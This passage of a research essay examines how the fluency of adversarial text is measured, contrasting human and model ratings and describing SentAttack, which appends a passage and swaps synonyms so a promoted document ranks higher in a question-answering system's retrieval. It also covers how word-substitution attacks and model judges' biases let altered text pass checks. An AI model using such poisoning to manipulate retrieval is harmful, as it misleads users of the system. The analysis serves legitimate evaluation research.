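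The closest evidence on language models' own prose comes from fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people rated 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human stories averaged 3.44 for fluency and the models' stories 3.63, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' stories scored higher for authenticity, at 3.50 against 3.27, a small but statistically significant difference.

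These stories were new, not rewritten, and nobody asked the readers to look for tampering. The results still suggest that a good rewrite would lack the usual warning signs, such as the errors that cybersecurity courses teach people to look for in phishing emails. It may also be better to ask whether readers think a language model wrote the text. A reader might find nothing wrong with a polished review and still believe that a model wrote it, which on a review site could be reason enough to ignore it.

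### SentAttack's fluency rating

Because surveys are slow and expensive, many researchers now ask a language model to rate fluency. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attack on the search stage of a question-answering system. The attack appends a second document to the one the attacker wants to promote, then swaps words for synonyms until the combined text ranks higher. The fluency test would work the same way for any attack, including those on classifiers.

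The prompt defines the scale as follows:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Very hard to read, almost incomprehensible |
| 2 | Difficult, with errors that hinder understanding |
| 3 | Understandable but somewhat awkward |
| 4 | Mostly fluent, with errors that don't affect readability |
| 5 | Perfectly fluent, with no noticeable errors |

GPT-4o-mini rated 32 texts per attack, using a prompt that told it to ignore content, meaning and whether the text was an adversarial attack. SentAttack averaged 3.77, and MCARA, an earlier attack that changes individual words, averaged 3.81. Wei and colleagues reasonably call the two comparable, because a gap of 0.04 means nothing with so few texts. They did not check the model's ratings against human ratings.

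A high score on this prompt is weak evidence that readers would not suspect an alteration. In one of the paper's case studies, the query concerns the president of a community college, and the appended passages include explanations of the verb "linger". A reader who found one at the end of an unrelated document would surely notice, but a judge that ignores content would not lower the score because of it. An automatic coherence check also barely distinguished the attacked documents, which averaged 0.81, from natural ones, which averaged 0.82.

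### Do language models agree with people about fluency?

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, directly tested whether readers notice adversarial changes to a text. Three English teachers and ChatGPT rated the fluency of news headlines from 1 to 5, before and after three word-substitution attacks, with 100 headlines per attack. One of the attacks, PWWS, takes its synonyms from a dictionary database.

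| Headlines | Teachers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.55 | 4.32 |
| TextFooler | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 |

The teachers and ChatGPT both rated the unaltered headlines highest, BAE's second and those from the other two attacks well below. ChatGPT's ratings can therefore distinguish a clumsy attack from a better one, but they understate the damage BAE does. The teachers rated BAE's headlines 1.54 points below the originals, while ChatGPT rated them only 0.61 points below. One possible explanation is that BAE chooses substitutes that a language model scores as likely, and ChatGPT doesn't detect when such words are odd.

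Agreement on individual texts was much weaker. Chiang and Lee also had the teachers and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rate the grammar of 400 stories. Kendall's τ between the teachers' and the model's ratings was 0.14 for human-written stories and 0.12 for machine-written ones. This measure is roughly the share of story pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The teachers also agreed only weakly with each other, so the model doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

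### A preference for model-written prose

Those judges are several generations old, but newer ones have a bias that matters more for prompted rewrites. Tutone and colleagues had an open-source language model rate the same 200 stories that people had rated. It gave every model-written story 5.00 for fluency and the human stories an average of 4.43. This 0.57 gap is three times the gap in people's ratings. With such a judge, a prompted attacker could appear to improve a text's fluency just by putting it in a language model's style. The judge also couldn't rank a prompted attacker against a fine-tuned one if both always scored 5.

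A lack of typos can explain at most part of the judge's perfect scores for the models' stories. If 5 means "no noticeable errors", as in SentAttack's prompt, a story by a current model may well deserve it, while stories on Reddit contain typos. But the judge also gave the models' stories a perfect average for originality and value, where people saw no clear difference. The study used only one judge, and others may be less biased.

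*Blind to the Human Touch* lists earlier findings that language models often prefer other models' texts to human ones, and that some prefer their own most of all. *Judging the Judges* tested whether a preference for text with headings and bullet points reflects readability. Two human readers and five model judges compared the same 30 pairs. The human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often.

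A more careful prompt might help. The fluency prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs the judge not to count text as defective for being too casual or not polished enough, and to ignore whether it sounds human-written. SentAttack's prompt has no such instructions, and its top score requires text that "reads naturally", which leaves the judge to decide what that means.

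Instructing the judge may not remove its preference for predictable text, however. In the story experiment, the judge tended to give lower ratings to texts with higher perplexity under the same model, on all eleven qualities it rated, including surprise. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also treats a preference for low perplexity as a known bias of model judges, though it found that perplexity only partly explains why they favour some languages over others. Wei and colleagues report perplexity alongside GPT-4o-mini's rating, as many studies do. If the judge partly favours predictable text, the two measures can agree and both be wrong about what a reader would notice.
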